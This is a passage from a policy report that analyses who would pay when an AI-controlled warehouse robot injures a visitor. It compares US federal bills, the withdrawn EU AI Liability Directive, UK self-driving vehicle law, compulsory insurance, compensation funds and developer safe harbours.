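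If the released weights were at fault, the visitor could sue both companies. If fine-tuning erased the safe behaviour, the robot maker would normally be the only one liable. The warehouse that raised the speed limit would probably be liable for intentional misuse. The bill would not cover a weak mechanical force limiter because it is not an AI system, so state law would still decide that case.

Under the most unusual rule, a deployer may have to pay in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and can then seek reimbursement. In the fine-tuning case, the warehouse would pay the visitor 400,000 euros and recover at most 50,000 from the robot maker. If the developer can pay and the warehouse did nothing wrong, the court must dismiss the claim against the warehouse.

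The bill seems to be written for cases with a single developer. It does not specify whether the warehouse must take on the liability of an insolvent robot maker when a solvent model developer is also in the case. If the model's weights were sound, the model developer owes nothing, so the warehouse probably has to.

This rule makes the warehouse pay for a fault it could not have found. But the warehouse chose the robot maker and could have asked for proof of insurance, while the visitor had no say in that choice. This argument is good for businesses but weaker for households. The definition of a deployer includes people who use AI for themselves, so a family with a kitchen robot might have to pay in place of the robot's bankrupt maker.

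The AI LEAD Act also bans any term in a developer's contract that waives a deployer's rights or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm. The "as is" clauses in the Apache and MIT licences might therefore be unenforceable against the warehouse, and against the robot maker if it counts as a deployer. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's bills, the Act does not expressly ban clauses that require other companies to indemnify the developer. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so a developer might also be liable for lost orders. But the Act gives the right to sue to individuals and attorneys general, and it is unclear whether a company could sue under it.

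In *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg objects that the bill would apply to lawsuits filed after its enactment even if the harm came earlier. That rule is particularly hard on developers of open models, who cannot withdraw copies they released under the old rules. Congress could solve the problem by limiting the bill to models released after enactment.

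The bill is still in the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to *AI LEAD Act* on the bill tracker PolicySoup. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Newer proposals are narrower. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by AI agents, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would not help someone hit by a robot. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act might, because it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

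### Why the EU withdrew its AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022, together with the new product liability rules. It would have helped people who have to prove carelessness under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a company's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output.

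In February 2025 the Commission announced in its annual work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the EU's lawmakers. It completed the withdrawal in October. Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the Product Liability Directive and the AI Act. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty.

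The criticism about overlap is largely right for the robot maker, which is strictly liable for defects anyway, but not for the warehouse or a university lab that publishes its control policy non-commercially. The Product Liability Directive covers neither of them, so to hold either one liable, the visitor has to prove that it was careless. The withdrawn proposal could have made this easier if the robot's AI was high-risk.

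### One party that answers to the victim

A 2025 study for the European Parliament by the Italian legal scholar Andrea Bertolini proposed strict liability for high-risk AI systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The victim would not have to find out which company made the mistake. The operator would pay first and then seek reimbursement from the other companies.

Britain already does something similar for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised vehicle must have one "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible to the regulator for how the vehicle drives. The entity must be in good financial standing. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim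 against anyone else who is liable.

If a similar law required the warehouse to insure its robots, the insurer would pay the visitor 400,000 euros in all four versions of the accident. If the released weights were at fault, the insurer might recover 300,000 from the developer and 100,000 from the robot maker. If the warehouse had raised the speed limit against the terms of its policy, the insurer could recover the money from the warehouse. This would resemble the British rule for owners who make prohibited changes to a vehicle's software.

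If the law made the robot maker the single operator but did not require insurance, the visitor would still collect only 50,000 euros from a maker with little money. The warehouse is easier to identify and often richer, but it knows the least about the policy that controls the robot.

One objection is that the other companies may become careless if somebody else always pays first. Recourse solves this only if it is worth pursuing. If proving a fault in the weights takes a 350,000-euro investigation, an insurer with a single claim of 300,000 euros against the developer would lose money by pursuing it. But if five of its customers had the same accident, one investigation could support claims worth 1.5 million euros. An insurer that covers many makes of robot could also notice a shared flaw that no single victim or robot maker would see.

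In Europe, the insurer still could not use a product liability claim to recover its payout from a non-commercial university lab that released its weights for free. The visitor would receive the full sum regardless, but the lab would have little financial reason to improve the weights.

### Liability that follows control

Each company could instead answer only for what it controls. The developer would be responsible for the released weights, the robot maker for the fine-tuning and the force limiter, and the warehouse for its settings. The main difficulty is proving who controlled what at the time of the accident.

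*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical system for recording in advance who is responsible, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It covers AI agents of all kinds, including robots. A register would link every AI system to a legally responsible person or company. The companies would allocate liability among themselves in contracts that software can read. A program called a "legal interlock" would check the robot's actions against those contracts and record the results.

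In the speed-limit version, the interlock could stop the arm from exceeding the agreed speed, or record who approved the change. Blycha and colleagues also propose that a military system should lose its authority to act if it learns something new without permission. A similar check in a warehouse could show whether and when the robot maker had replaced the released weights.

The interlock would be much less useful against a mistake by the policy itself. It can check whether a robot has permission to lift a box, but an arm with that permission can still hit a visitor. The contracts would need precise physical limits, such as a maximum speed near people, and the robot would need a reliable way to measure whether it is within them.

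The developer also cannot sign a contract with a robot maker that downloads the model anonymously. Blycha and colleagues suggest that organisations admit only registered agents to their systems. A warehouse could likewise refuse to buy unregistered robots, which would give the robot maker a reason to register. But the developer would be bound only if it chose to take part.

The visitor would learn sooner which company to sue, but that wouldn't help if the company were bankrupt. The visitor is not a party to any of the contracts, so ordinary liability law would still have to protect them. Blycha and colleagues list residual common-law liability and participants outside the framework among the limits of their design. They also warn that strict liability could discourage the use of AI agents if companies have no practical way to manage and insure the risk.

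### Safe harbours for developers

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability in exchange for safety work. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect the developer of a frontier model from claims over "critical harms" if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supports the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

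The bill would not affect the visitor's claim, because it covers only critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. After a disaster of that kind, it would excuse the developer unless the developer had been at least reckless, whereas the ARCH Act would make the developer pay without any proof of fault.

A safe harbour for ordinary injuries would matter much more to robot developers. Dean Ball (*How Should AI Liability Work?*, Hyperdimensional) suggests protecting developers that follow industry best practices, because unlimited lawsuits could badly damage American software innovation. Haykel (*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, 2025) explains that immunity could also encourage companies to be open about their practices. Without immunity, a developer may avoid testing because the results could help victims in court.

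A safe harbour for developers may leave a victim with nobody to sue who can pay. If a fault in the released weights injured the visitor, the only source of compensation would be a robot maker with 50,000 euros. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by denying protection to a developer that hid a known fault or never tested its policy around people. Even then, a visitor injured by an honest and careful developer's policy would lose 350,000 euros.

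Ball also sketches a system in which AI programs negotiate contracts that divide the risk between companies, with terms for compensating bystanders. Companies that took part would be immune from tort claims. One reader replied that the central question is what a careless developer owes to an injured person it has no contract with. The visitor is in that position. Lawmakers could set minimum terms for bystanders, as Ball suggests they could for users, but a company that downloads free weights doesn't negotiate with the developer.

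### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

Compulsory insurance for robot makers would close the gap without making the developer pay for other companies' mistakes. The insurer would pay the visitor the 400,000 euros even if the robot maker went bankrupt. A developer could keep publishing weights for free, though the insurer could still claim against it if a defect in the released weights caused the harm.

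Insurance can also make poor companies more careful. In the earlier example, a robot maker with 50,000 euros refused to spend 10,000 a year on a force limiter that would have prevented 30,000 euros of harm a year. If the maker had to buy full cover and the insurer priced the risk accurately, fitting the limiter would cut its premium by about 30,000 euros a year, saving it about 20,000 a year after paying for the limiter.

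The weak point of this proposal is the price of insurance, because insurers have few robot accidents from which to calculate premiums. High premiums could drive small robot makers out of business, even safe ones. This objection is partly answered by the fact that a company unable to insure its robots is already imposing the risk on visitors and staff. Insurers could also share the largest losses. Ball points to the American nuclear industry's federally supported collective insurance as a possible model for catastrophic AI risks.

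A compensation fund could cover victims whom no insurer pays. In the earlier example, when each company owed only its own share, the victims of 20 poor robot makers were left with 225,000 euros of unpaid losses a year. If the industry sold 5,000 robots a year, a levy of 45 euros per robot would cover those losses, but not the fund's administrative costs.

A fund that pays regardless of fault would also be much faster than a lawsuit. But a flat levy would cost a careful company as much as a careless one. The fund could charge more for robots with worse accident records, or recover its money from whichever company was responsible. Either change would require it to investigate accidents, which would make it somewhat slower.

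### Federal limits on state liability laws

Most American liability law comes from the states, and the federal government has been trying to restrict their AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

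None of these measures is a statute. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. Colorado replaced its act in May before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's challenge.

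Congress could override state law, and its drafts differ widely in how far they would go:

- The Trump America AI Act, a draft from March, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers and override some state laws, but let states protect people more strongly (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).
- A House draft from June would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).
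- A Senate draft from September combines a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. It preserves generally applicable law, so the visitor could still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims. The act would be more likely to block the Future of Life Institute's bills, because they single out AI developers. The act's restrictions don't cover liability, but a developer could argue that they block the product liability bill's rules on keeping test records and incident reports.

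In November Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two sponsors, proposed changing it so that more protective state laws would survive. The AI LEAD Act takes the same approach. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. That improves the prospects for a federal minimum that states may exceed, though President Trump could still veto it.
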